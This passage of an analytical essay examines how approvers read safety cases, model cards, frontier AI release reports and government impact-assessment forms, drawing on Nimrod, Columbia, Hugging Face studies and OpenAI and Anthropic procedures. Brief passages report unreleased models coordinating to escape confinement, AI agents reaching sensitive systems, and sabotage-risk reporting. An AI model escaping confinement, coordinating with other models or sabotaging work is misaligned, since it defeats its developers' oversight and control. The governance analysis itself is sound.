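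The Nimrod's safety case also lacked information from the people who knew the aircraft best, the aircrew and engineers at its home base, RAF Kinloss. They had no part in writing it, and very few knew it existed. Their knowledge might have made the document longer but more useful.

Haddon-Cave also said that the handover and signing took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon". So although the safety case was long, some of its approvers relied on a short presentation of it. The presenters had written the safety case and had a reason not to dwell on unfinished work. In this respect Nimrod resembles Columbia, and it is weaker evidence against long documents than it first appears. QinetiQ's representatives could have learned about the open hazards by reading the reports.

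As at NASA, the document was one of many causes. Haddon-Cave also blamed years of reorganisation and a target to cut the defence logistics organisation's costs by 20% in five years. Staff also missed warning signs, including a ruptured hot-air duct on another Nimrod in November 2004. Even so, he concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident.

### Haddon-Cave's criteria for safety cases

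Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "Risk Cases", because he thought the old name encouraged people to assume safety. He recommended that each one should be:

- succinct;
- home-grown, meaning that the armed services or their regulator write it themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft;
- accessible;
- proportionate to the risks;
- easy to understand;
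- "document-lite".

Each type of aircraft would have one concise Risk Case, supported by a single register of risks, which staff would keep up to date throughout the aircraft's service. This is similar to a layered document. Lord Cullen had made a related suggestion after the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, that a safety case could explain the methods used and where to find the details without including every detail.

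Shortening the safety case would not be enough to meet these criteria. BAE Systems could have left the open hazards out of a short document, just as it avoided mentioning them at the handover. Haddon-Cave therefore also endorsed advice from John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York. They thought a safety case should argue that the risks are under control, not that the system is safe, and should identify where more work is needed. A Nimrod safety case written this way would have had to draw attention to H73.

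The criticisms have influenced later guidance. The Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual on safety cases for military aircraft, explains the mistakes in the Nimrod safety case, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for inspectors has an appendix on them. AI developers have since started to adopt safety cases too. But Haddon-Cave drew his criteria from diagnosing failures, and the inquiry did not test whether shorter safety cases lead reviewers to find more hazards.

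### Approvers who expected good news

The Columbia managers received a summary that left out the main reason to doubt its conclusion. The Nimrod's approvers had reports that recorded the unfinished work, but they did not read them carefully enough to find it. One sentence could have given each group the information it missed. McCormack could have told the managers that nobody had tested the model on debris even a hundredth as large as the foam, and BAE Systems could have told its customer that 40% of the hazards were still open.

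It is harder to know whether the approvers would have acted on such a sentence, because past success had made them confident. Foam had hit shuttles for two decades without destroying one. The Nimrod had flown for 30 years, and Haddon-Cave found that people working on its safety case widely assumed it was "safe anyway". People who assume a vehicle is safe may treat a warning as a formality, whether on a slide or in a thick report.

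Haddon-Cave criticised the Nimrod's approvers for failing to ask intelligent questions. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that leaders argue the opposite side when everyone agrees, and imagined a shuttle manager asking for proof that Columbia was unharmed. The engineers could not have provided that proof without the photographs that Ham had stopped NASA from getting.

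## Model cards: how long they are, what they omit and who can use them

Columbia's managers could question the engineers who had analysed the foam strike, but someone who downloads an AI model from a public website may have little to rely on except its model card. Most research on these cards studies those on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and each model's page displays its card.

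### What the original proposal asked for

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* proposed a record of one to two pages, with nine sections covering basic details, intended use, factors that could affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and further caveats. Developers would also name unsuitable uses, an idea borrowed from warning labels on food and toys.

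The proposal mainly called for developers to report results separately for different groups of people and for combinations of groups, because a single accuracy figure can hide a serious failure. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and later work showed that such systems made a disproportionate number of errors on darker-skinned women. Although a card with these results is quick to read, preparing it takes a long time because someone must first test the model on each group.

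Under the proposal, organisations would consult the cards when deciding whether to adopt a model, so the intended readers included approvers. But developers could adapt the sections and keep their training methods private.

### How long the cards are

*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 66,909 models that were on Hugging Face in February 2026. The median card had 451 words among the most downloaded tenth of models and 234 words among the least downloaded 80%. At Brysbaert's average reading speed, these take about two minutes and one minute to read. Typical cards are therefore at least as short as originally proposed, and a busy approver could read one in full. If an approver relying on such a card misses a flaw, the most likely reason is that the card omits it.

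These figures leave out the most obscure models, because Wu and colleagues excluded any with fewer than two "likes" from users. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (Bajcsy and Keyrouz, 2026) counted 2,305,649 models on the site in December 2025, about a third of which had no card. That is an improvement on October 2022, when 57% of models had none, according to *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024). Some card files contain no written documentation. Fourteen of those that Bajcsy and Keyrouz downloaded, totalling 56.5 gigabytes, contained the models' numerical coefficients instead.

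Longer cards don't necessarily contain more information about risk. Wu and colleagues examined 18 cards for popular models, with a median length of about 1,040 words. Seventeen included sample code for running the model. A keyword check found material on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in only 12, although it could have missed warnings in unusual wording. Much of the extra length seems to help people use the model, which is a reasonable purpose for a card but doesn't help them decide whether to use it.

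### What the cards leave out

Three studies counted how often cards cover particular topics. Liang and colleagues used software to search 32,111 cards for keywords that identified each section. Mehraj, Cao and colleagues, in *AI Model Cards*, read the full text of 90 popular cards from four websites. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, graded 100 Hugging Face cards on whether they covered a topic in detail, merely mentioned it or ignored it. The table's last column includes mere mentions, and a dash means the study gave no comparable figure.

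| Topic | All cards, October 2022 | 100 most downloaded, October 2022 | 90 popular cards, April 2025 | 100 cards, December 2025 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 74% | 81% | 43% | – |
| Evaluation | 15% | 47% | 40% | over 90% |
| Limitations | 17% | 39% | 42% | – |
| Bias | – | – | 26% | about 60% |
| Misuse or unsuitable uses | – | – | 17% | about 60% |
| Safety | – | – | 14% | about 65% |

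The columns do not establish a trend, because the researchers chose different cards and counted differently. For example, the training figure for 2025 covers only information about training data, while the 2022 figures also include technical settings. The high percentages in the last column depend on counting superficial statements. Mamirov and colleagues found that cards usually described a model's architecture and test scores in detail, but often mentioned safety, bias and limitations only superficially. They also found 97 different headings for information about usage, which makes comparing two models tedious.

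Even a section with the right heading may not help an approver much. Among the 100 most downloaded models in Liang and colleagues' data, 89% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer. In typical disclaimers across the site, developers warned that a model was "not intended for production" or was not a clinical diagnostic tool. Such a disclaimer may protect the developer, but a hospital can't learn from it how the model fails or how often. The evaluation sections tended to give overall scores without the breakdown by group that was the main request in the original proposal.

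*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten model cards with 43 ethical requirements, drawn mostly from published guidelines. All ten cards described the quality of the model's data, training or results. Four of the five cards that earlier studies had praised included some assessment of risk, compared with two of the five for models trending at the time. The sample is tiny, but the findings fit the larger studies, in which developers wrote more about what their models could do than about what might go wrong.

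Writers may skip these sections partly because they are hard to write. Hugging Face's *User Studies* surveyed eight people, including engineers, a lawyer and an executive assistant. On average, they ranked the section on bias, risks and limitations second among those they would read first, but found it the hardest to write. Developers also have an obvious reason not to advertise a model's faults.

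### An experiment with fuller cards

Liang and colleagues tested whether better cards affect a model's downloads. They chose 42 popular models whose cards were missing or had no more than 100 words, and one of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote new ones. The new cards averaged 597 words and took about 40 minutes each. The team then compared the models' average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the change with those of 92 similar models whose cards stayed the same.

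Liang and colleagues added the cards in two batches, a week apart in November 2022. In the first batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for the comparison group. In the second batch, of 16 models, downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), with no significant change in the comparison group. The researchers suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but the holiday fell within three weeks of both batches and should have affected the comparison models too. The average effect of a fuller card is therefore uncertain.

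Downloads are also an ambiguous measure of a card's value to an approver, because a card that clearly explained a model's weaknesses might succeed by steering unsuitable users away, which would reduce downloads. The writer could gather existing facts in 40 minutes, but could hardly have run new tests on different groups of people.

### Why a readable card can still be empty

Researchers measure readability in several ways. The cheapest is a formula. The Flesch–Kincaid formula, one of the best known, estimates the US school grade a reader needs from the length of the sentences and words:

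grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Here are two invented sentences from a model card:

- "This model may be biased." This has five words and seven syllables, which gives a grade of 2.9.
- "The classifier misidentifies twice as many darker-skinned women as lighter-skinned men." This has 11 words and 24 syllables, which gives a grade of 14.4.

By this measure, an eight-year-old could read the first sentence, while the second requires a university reading level. But an approver would learn who might be harmed, and roughly how much more often, only from the second. A developer who edited a card to lower its score could easily end up replacing sentences like the second with sentences like the first.

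Researchers can also test readers' comprehension or ask them to rate a document, though people can feel well informed when they are not, as in the stroke trial. None of these methods will detect an omission unless the researchers start with their own list of what the document should contain.

How well a list of required topics catches omissions in a model card depends on what counts as covering a topic. Hugging Face's card-writing tool suggests text for the section on bias, risks and limitations, based on cards for similar models. This helps people who have never written a card, and it may prompt others to add more. But if a developer accepts the suggestion unchanged, the card will contain a clear and plausible paragraph about risks even if nobody has tested the model for them, and a keyword search would count the section as complete.

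A scoring system can have a similar weakness. Yang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture*, propose a modular card with 217 possible items in eight sections. Each item's weight is the share of 240 popular projects that reported it, so an item that half of them reported gets 0.5. The weights show developers what to fill in first, and Yang and colleagues say they do not represent importance. But information that developers rarely disclose, such as how they handle incidents, adds little to the score. In the paper's worked example, a section counts as sufficient at 0.384 out of a possible 2.4, or 16%, so the word "sufficient" might lead an approver to overestimate how complete the section is.

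### What happened when people used the cards

For *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues interviewed 20 analysts who used AI models at work but had no degree-level training in machine learning, statistics or computer science. Each first thought aloud while exploring a standard model card for a model that labels text as positive or negative. Almost half could not correctly explain what the model did. Four thought it sorted text into categories but could not say which ones, and one mistook a dataset for the model. Three of those who explained it correctly were not confident in their answer.

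The information was split across the cards for two related models, so a simpler model might have caused less confusion. But an approver who doesn't know what a model does can't judge whether it is suitable, and these readers are more like the staff who choose AI tools at an ordinary company than trial volunteers are.

The analysts then tried an interactive card. It began with a short summary in plainer language, let readers open further details, and showed how the model performed on different groups. Readers could also type in sentences to see how the model labelled them. Eighteen of the 20 analysts found it easier to read and understand, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work. Some of the improvement may have come from practice and help, because everyone had already spent time on the standard card and the researchers demonstrated the interactive one before handing it over.

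The analysts preferred the new card with or without its interactive features, probably in large part because its summary and explanations were clearer. One analyst said they would lose patience after 30 or 40 seconds if a card took a lot of effort. At average speed, a person can read about 120 to 160 words in that time, so the choice of opening lines matters even in a 451-word card.

The new design helped less with safety and ethics. Only four participants said its examples on sensitive topics could stimulate discussion. One analyst had assumed that "bias" was a technical term for a modelling error, unrelated to discrimination, although a readability formula would treat the word as easy because it is short and common.

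Hugging Face's eight respondents found an existing standard card concise, complete and readable, but most found a fully interactive version overwhelming. Several suggested keeping a basic card and adding the interactive version for more advanced readers. Hugging Face's *Appendix*, which gives the responses in full, includes one person's complaint that cards were "usually either too concise or too verbose". Eight people are too few to settle which format is better.

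Yang and colleagues tested their modular card with 23 volunteers who had developed or used language models. The volunteers compared the original documents for three models with modular versions. Across the three comparisons, they preferred the modular version for quick understanding in 58 of 62 responses and chose it as the one they would consult in 61 of 63. All the volunteers saw the documents in the same order, and none had to answer questions about the contents.

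The modular versions of seven documents contained about 38% less prose on average while keeping all the facts. The count left out tables, so it may overstate the reduction in reading. When asked how much detail they preferred, 15 of the 23 volunteers chose one of the top two levels out of five. The volunteers seem to have liked having facts in predictable places, which a developer can arrange without cutting any.

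Participants in these user studies did not have to accept or reject a model for a real use, and the researchers did not plant a fault to see whether readers would find it. One analyst in Crisan and colleagues' study described the "many hoops" involved in getting sign-off for a machine learning tool and called the interactive card "a godsend". A clearer card might help that analyst's managers ask better questions, or it might just help the analyst persuade them.

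### Cards and summaries written by AI

Many developers leave their cards unfinished, and one remedy is to have AI write them. *MetaGAI* tested ten AI models by having each write cards using only the research paper about a model or dataset. The researchers compared the results with reference cards that also drew on the project's code repository and Hugging Face page. AI systems had written the reference cards too, and two human experts rated a sample of 100.

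The benchmark measured completeness as the share of the reference card's fields that the AI model filled in. Three AI judges also rated the quality of the text from 1 to 5. The table shows how four of the ten models scored on model cards.

| AI model | Quality rating | Reference fields filled in |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 4.55 | 79% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 4.28 | 22% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 4.03 | 19% |
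| Gemma-3-27B | 3.94 | 73% |

GPT-5-Mini got the second-highest quality rating of the ten, although it left out more than three-quarters of the fields. The judges rated the text the models produced, so a blank field did not necessarily lower a model's rating. A human approver could also overlook omissions, because a well-written page gives little indication of what is missing.

Even the best model omitted 21% of the fields. Giving it the code repository and web page as well made almost no difference, so missing sources were not the main problem. On average, the ten models filled in more than 70% of explicit fields such as basic details and performance, but less than half of more abstract ones such as ethical considerations. Human developers often neglect the abstract fields too. If nobody has tested a model for bias, an AI system has no results to report and can only leave the field blank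 or write something general.

All ten were small or inexpensive models from 2025. The best models available in late 2026 would probably omit less, but they would still depend on the developers having done the tests.

Summaries can also mislead by dropping a qualification or overstating a finding's scope. *MetaGAI* does not score either mistake separately, but it reports that the best model's cards used more hedging phrases and cross-references where the reference cards gave concrete specifications. Such a card could sound cautious while omitting the specific warning an approver needed.

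Before interviewing the analysts, Crisan and colleagues showed draft model cards to ten experts. One expert thought that a model performed well for a particular group, then noticed how few examples the result came from and changed their mind. A summary that kept the score but dropped the sample size would have contained only accurate statements and still left the expert with the wrong impression. To test whether an AI summariser makes such omissions, researchers could mark every important qualification in the original document beforehand and count how many remain in the summary.

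## Release documents at frontier AI companies

Most model cards on Hugging Face give an approver too little information. Some system cards from frontier companies, which build the most capable AI models, have a different problem because they take most of a working day to read. But system cards are mainly for people outside the company. The executives who decide whether to release a model have internal reports, and outsiders know very little about those.

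### What the public sees and what executives read

OpenAI staff record the results of tests for dangerous abilities in a Capabilities Report and describe planned protections in a Safeguards Report. Both go to the company's Safety Advisory Group before a release. For major releases, OpenAI promises to tell the public what it tested, what it found in each category of risk and why it went ahead, but it may redact or summarise this to protect safety or intellectual property. Employees can ask for a summary of the results and the group's recommendation, with limits on highly sensitive information.

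OpenAI also writes a Safety and Security Model Report to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. The *Frontier Governance Framework* treats this report as separate from the system card. It counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage as a catastrophe, whereas the *Preparedness Framework* sets the threshold at harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It also covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, which OpenAI left out of the *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. An executive who read only the Capabilities and Safeguards Reports might therefore approve a model without seeing any assessment of its potential for harmful manipulation.

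Anthropic also has internal and public versions of some documents. In February 2026 it published the "external-facing version" of a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, 2026). When Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in 2024, it found that some tests had lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as prompting it to reason step by step. Without them, a test can make a model look less capable than it is. Anthropic considered the risk of a large underestimate low. It disclosed the problem in its internal Capability Report, but anyone who approved a model using only the scores would have missed the main reason to doubt them.

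Neither of OpenAI's frameworks sets a length for the internal reports or a minimum time for reading them, and neither commits the company to publishing how often the Safety Advisory Group asks for changes. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, though secretive, has told the Senate how often its reviews led to substantive changes. A similar figure for the Safety Advisory Group would be much better evidence of its scrutiny than the length of a system card.

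Some important approvals also happen long before a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, reviewed OpenAI's oversight after an incident in which unreleased models coordinated to escape their confinement. It pointed out that employees had decided how to test a model of unknown capability, whether to supervise it, and how soon to resume training after a partial fix. A system card published at launch comes too late to affect these decisions.

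### How long system cards have become

Anthropic's published safety assessment of one Claude model in 2024 was only a few pages long. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview was 244 pages long. Google's model cards are much shorter than that. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes a 186-page Anthropic report from August 2026. Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if the safeguards in that report were in place.

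The table gives estimated reading times for these documents at Brysbaert's average speed, assuming 400 words a page. That word count may be too high for pages with large charts.

| Text | Pages | Approximate words | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview system card | 244 | 97,600 | 6.8 hours |
| Anthropic's August 2026 report | 186 | 74,400 | 5.2 hours |
| Seven pages of the Mythos card | 7 | 2,800 | 12 minutes |

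The last row is included because of a complaint that only seven of the Mythos card's 244 pages, or about 3%, were about the claim that mattered most. Seven pages can be enough if they contain the evidence, and an approver could read them before a meeting, but only by knowing which seven to read. Someone who starts at page one and stops after an hour will have read about the first 36 pages, whether or not they cover the largest risks. Haddon-Cave criticised military safety cases for a similar fault.

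Some of the extra length has a good explanation, which is that when a test no longer gives a clear answer, a careful company has to explain its reasoning, and this takes more pages than reporting a score. Anthropic's policy in early 2026 called for a fuller safety argument once a model could automate enough AI research to cross a set threshold. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and involved more subjective judgement than it would have liked. It had noted the difficulty with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, and had committed at that model's launch to writing a sabotage report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable.

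Other pages help an approver much less. Results from tests that every recent model passes easily, or descriptions of company policy that has not changed since the last release, can fill a chapter without affecting the decision. Researchers and customers may find this material useful, but an executive looking for a reason to delay the launch has to go through it first.

### The case for publishing everything

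Publishing the full document can be worthwhile even if few people read all of it. A biologist can check the biology chapter and a security researcher can check the hacking chapter, so together outsiders may cover more than any single approver could. Staff may also write more carefully if they know specialists will check their work. A hospital or government agency choosing a model can't ask for a missing test result if it doesn't know the test took place.

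After Anthropic published version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the rules it sets itself for managing severe risks, outside readers pointed out that one of its thresholds was unclear. It could have meant AI doubling the speed of progress in AI capabilities or merely doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic confirmed in the next version that it meant the first. Although this was an ambiguity in a policy rather than a hidden danger in a model, an approver who took the second meaning could have applied the wrong test.

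Full publication also has drawbacks. A detailed account of how a model helped testers plan an attack could help a real attacker, and staff may be less frank about their doubts if competitors and lawyers will read them. Some redaction is therefore reasonable, but outsiders cannot tell whether a detail was removed because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing, unless someone independent has seen both versions.

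### How OpenAI approves a release

In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* because a model called Astra had come close to a critical level of hacking ability, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Under version 2, dated April 2025, the process has six steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on any new or updated model that could plausibly reach a danger threshold not covered by an existing Safeguards Report. They decide in advance which scores would suggest that it has.
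2. They put the results in a Capabilities Report, with any observations that affect how to interpret them. The Safety Advisory Group then decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, or asks for a "deep dive", which can include attempts by experts to misuse the model.
3. If the model has crossed it, staff write a Safeguards Report. This lists the ways in which severe harm could occur, matches each with safeguards, and covers how well those work, the residual risk and any notable limitations of the information.
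4. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or proposes stronger safeguards or different conditions.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive has chosen, makes the decision and accepts any residual risk.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

Setting the scores in advance should make it harder for the group to explain away a bad result the way the Columbia engineers did. The group could still do so, because OpenAI also lets it use "holistic judgment" about the evidence. That discretion is useful when the group distrusts a reassuring score, but it also makes it easier to dismiss an alarming one.

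The sections on residual risk and limitations are probably the most useful parts of the Safeguards Report, because they give the approver an obvious place to look for bad news. They could still become disclaimers, like many limitations sections on Hugging Face. It would help if the writers had to name the result that worried them most.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has less power than an ethics committee, which can stop a study. The company's leadership appoints the group's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decisions for the group. Leadership can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The group is supposed to keep its requests for further action as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. These rules prevent a small group from blocking a launch indefinitely, but they also mean the people most likely to read the reports closely do not make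 the decision.

The chief executive receives the group's recommendation and the reasons for it. This could be the most important approval document in practice, and the framework does not require the chief executive to read the longer reports behind it. A summary from the group is at least safer than one from the product team, for the same reason that a summary from an ethics board's primary reviewer is safer than one from the researcher. The group can include independent experts' opinions in the material it reviews but does not have to.

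OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards because it can reuse those from earlier releases. This saves a lot of repeated work, but it creates the same difficulty as the near-identical affidavits in Utah, where a judge could safely skip to the new part only after reading the original. An approver who gets a two-page update to an old Safeguards Report needs to know what has changed and whether the old evidence still applies to a more capable model.

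### Dissent reports and vetoes

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for a different decision, whether to start or continue reinforcement learning on a frontier model. In this kind of training, a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores. OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any such training run. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that on the same day, OpenAI announced it had paused training of its newest models after a growing number of reports that AI agents had reached sensitive systems and behaved unexpectedly.

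*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how the review should work. The training team prepares a safety case. Another employee writes a dissent report, including an independent assessment of the risk, and the training team has to respond. The safety case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any of them can veto the training run.

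The dissent report seems the most promising feature of these procedures. In most of the reviews described so far, the approver had to notice a flaw in a document written to persuade them. Here somebody has the job of finding flaws and writing them down before the approvers decide. The Nimrod's independent adviser approved a safety case without reading it, which would be harder for a critic who had to write a report. The Columbia managers might have asked different questions if they had received even one page arguing that the foam could have breached the wing.

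The dissenter's report also adds pages, but unlike the others, these show a busy leader which parts of the safety case are in dispute. Leaders need to see the criticism itself, not just the training team's account of how it addressed the criticism. OpenAI could check whether the reports are working by counting how often they lead to a change in a training run. It could also plant a fault in a safety case and see whether the dissenter finds it.

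Each leader can veto a release, so the leaders have more power over releases than the Safety Advisory Group does. But extra reviewers help most if they work independently, as with several ethics boards reviewing one study. If the leaders all rely on the same short presentation, they may all miss the same flaw. Each may also assume that another has read the whole safety case.

The leaders in charge of a training run, such as the head or vice-president of research, are responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident. The guidelines make this part of their performance reviews, which gives them a reason to take the safety case seriously. But a research leader may also hold a veto over the run, and this veto may be a weaker check than the others because a research leader is less likely than the head of safety to block a run that their own department wants to start.

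The guidelines also give the Safety and Security Committee access to the safety cases, and auditors should get enough access to check them. If a problem such as a newly discovered security flaw might invalidate a safety case, the company should begin procedures to pause every affected run. This makes the safety case more useful after approval, as long as someone keeps checking it against current conditions.

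All of this was still being put into practice when the guidelines appeared, and OpenAI worded them as recommendations. They also apply to training runs, so they are not evidence that anyone writes a dissent report before a product launch. In November OpenAI described separate reviews before employees can use a new model and before the public can. More reviews give the company more chances to catch a flaw, especially one that appears only when staff start using the model. But later reviewers may assume that earlier ones settled the difficult questions, much as one ethics board largely accepted the science of studies that a respected funder had already approved.

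### Whether insiders can be frank

The value of a dissent report depends on its writer's willingness to annoy colleagues. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work in ways that had been normal until then. OpenAI disputes their account. It said that they had broken policies on handling sensitive information and were not dismissed for raising safety concerns, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

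The three have an obvious interest in the dispute, and their letter does not show that anyone has softened a dissent report. But the effect they describe would be hard to detect from outside. A mild dissent report might mean that the safety case was strong or that the writer was worried about their job, and the approver could not tell which from the report alone.

Outside reviewers have less to fear from the company's managers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The assessors work in a secure environment at the company and can talk to employees. The protocols also cover conflicts of interest, disputes and the publication of findings. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case had warned about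 having to react to a public paper without the material behind it, and the pilot could solve that problem. It will help approvers most if the assessors report before a decision and can say publicly when the company has ignored them.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Under version 3.0, it publishes Risk Reports that quantify the risk from all its deployed models together, and Frontier Safety Roadmaps with detailed safety goals. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, explains that the Risk Reports also give the company's reasons for continuing to develop and deploy its models. Anthropic can state in them that it considers the risk from the whole industry unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed.

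A report on all the models together can reveal risks that separate system cards miss, such as several models sharing one weak safeguard. Putting a number on the risk also lets approvers ask what would make it ten times higher. But a figure for an event that has never happened depends heavily on assumptions and could reassure a hurried reader more than the evidence justifies.

Under version 3.0, the report needs approval from both the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission, when the decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to a world that already has other companies' models in it. Extra approval makes sense because a company under pressure can easily persuade itself that a competitor would release something similar anyway. OpenAI has a comparable rule for relaxing its safeguards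 when a rival has released a dangerous model without them. It must first conclude that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly admit that it is doing so, and stay more protective than the rival. The rule does not mention board approval.

Version 3.0 required outside review only if the model was both "highly capable", which GovAI calls a very high bar, and covered by a report that was "significantly redacted". The second condition is sensible as far as it goes, because someone independent should see what the public can't. But Anthropic decided whether its own redactions were significant. An unredacted report could also contain a serious mistake, and nobody outside the company would have been required to look for it.

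Version 3.2, in April, partly fixed this. The Trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, Anthropic's choice of reviewers needs the Trust's approval, and Anthropic must brief the Trust regularly. These changes are more likely to deepen scrutiny than another chapter of test results would be, because a body outside management can now demand a second opinion. How much they help will depend on whether the Trust uses that power when nothing has obviously gone wrong.

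Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, with separate sections on the reports' contents, procedures, redactions and external review. It was the fifth version in less than five months. Several of the changes were small, and it is better to correct a mistake quickly than to leave it in place, but directors who learned the rules in February could have been applying outdated ones by summer.

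### Approving models at speed

In the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI wrote that it could develop and deploy better models "more often than ever" and therefore needed tests that could keep up. Its solution was to run automated tests on every model the framework covers and hold slower deep dives periodically, or when the Safety Advisory Group asks for one. This could free people to concentrate on the difficult cases, but it could also mean that nobody looks closely at a model whose scores fall just short of the threshold. A similar problem arises in ethics review when a risky study is sent to expedited review because of a form.

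Anthropic's experience in 2024 shows a conflict between speed and quality. It was supposed to repeat its tests every three months and finished one set three days late. The company said the delay gave its teams time to improve the tests and produced better results. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work, but a model can improve a great deal in that time.

Frequent releases also affect whether the documents stay accurate. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the Model Report for its most capable models. It can decide against an update if, for example, it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. Skipping the update may save staff time, but customers can keep using the old model after the new one arrives.

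Commercial pressure makes it harder to slow down. In August 2026 OpenAI was introducing new safety practices while Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause, and Axios noted that this could put them on different release schedules just as both were preparing to go public. An executive under this pressure might get a document as long as the Mythos card a few days before a planned launch. Reading it properly would take a full day, and finding a serious problem could delay the launch by weeks.

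## Government and corporate forms for approving AI systems

A government department or company that wants to use a model has to decide for itself whether to approve it, whatever the developer decided before release. Many use a form for this. A form is a short approval document in which someone else sets the questions, so the person filling it in can't skip an awkward topic without leaving a visible blank. But that person still decides what to write in each answer, and usually belongs to the team that wants the system.

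Unlike trial volunteers or judges, the officials and managers who sign these forms do approve AI systems, but there is much less evidence about how carefully they read. Most available studies check whether forms exist and whether each box contains an answer.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for any system that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client, according to the Government of Canada. The current version, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning measures to manage the risk. The scoring has four steps:

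1. The answers about risk add up to a raw impact score of at most 169. Questions about data can contribute up to 55 points, and questions about the system's effects up to 52.
2. The answers about mitigation add up to a separate score of at most 77.
3. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, which takes 62 points, the tool deducts 15% from the raw score.
4. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level. Up to 25% is Level I (little or no impact), up to 50% is Level II, up to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV (very high impact).

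Suppose a department wants to use software to choose which benefit claims to investigate, and its true answers to the assessment give a raw score of 95. The table shows three possible outcomes.

| Invented case | Raw score | Mitigation score | Final score | Share of 169 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigation just below the cut-off | 95 | 61 | 95 | 56% | III |
| One more point for mitigation | 95 | 62 | 80.75 | 48% | II |
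| Team doesn't know answers worth 12 risk points | 83 | 61 | 83 | 49% | II |

In the second case, one extra point for mitigation moves the system down a level. Any scoring system with cut-offs has this problem, and here the deduction cannot lower a system by more than one level.

The third case is more worrying. Under the instructions, a team that doesn't know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the team gets no credit, but for risk questions it makes an uninvestigated system look safer than an investigated one. The department has to complete the assessment again before launch, when it should know more, so it may correct some of these answers.

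The level determines how much review the system gets. Higher levels require more demanding peer review and more human involvement in decisions. Every level requires legal advice, testing and a way for clients to challenge decisions.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a tool that helps organise Employment Insurance work gives a raw score of 30, which put the tool in Level I. The 20-page document lists "None" under "Peer review". Level I may well be correct for this tool, but the department's own answers determined whether anyone else had to check them. Similarly, a researcher's answers on a form can lead to a risky study receiving only expedited ethics review.

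Departments must publish the final assessment, which lets outsiders read the answers but doesn't show whether anyone sent back an earlier draft. Scores are also hard to compare over time because the government has changed both the questions and the scoring (World Privacy Forum, 2024).

### Public records in the UK and Australia

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard asks public bodies to describe the algorithmic tools they use. The first tier of each record briefly explains in plain language what the tool does and why. The second tier gives more detail about who is responsible, how staff use the tool in decisions, what data it relies on, and what risks it carries. This is close to a layered document, but its main readers are members of the public, who are informed about the tool and don't need to approve it.

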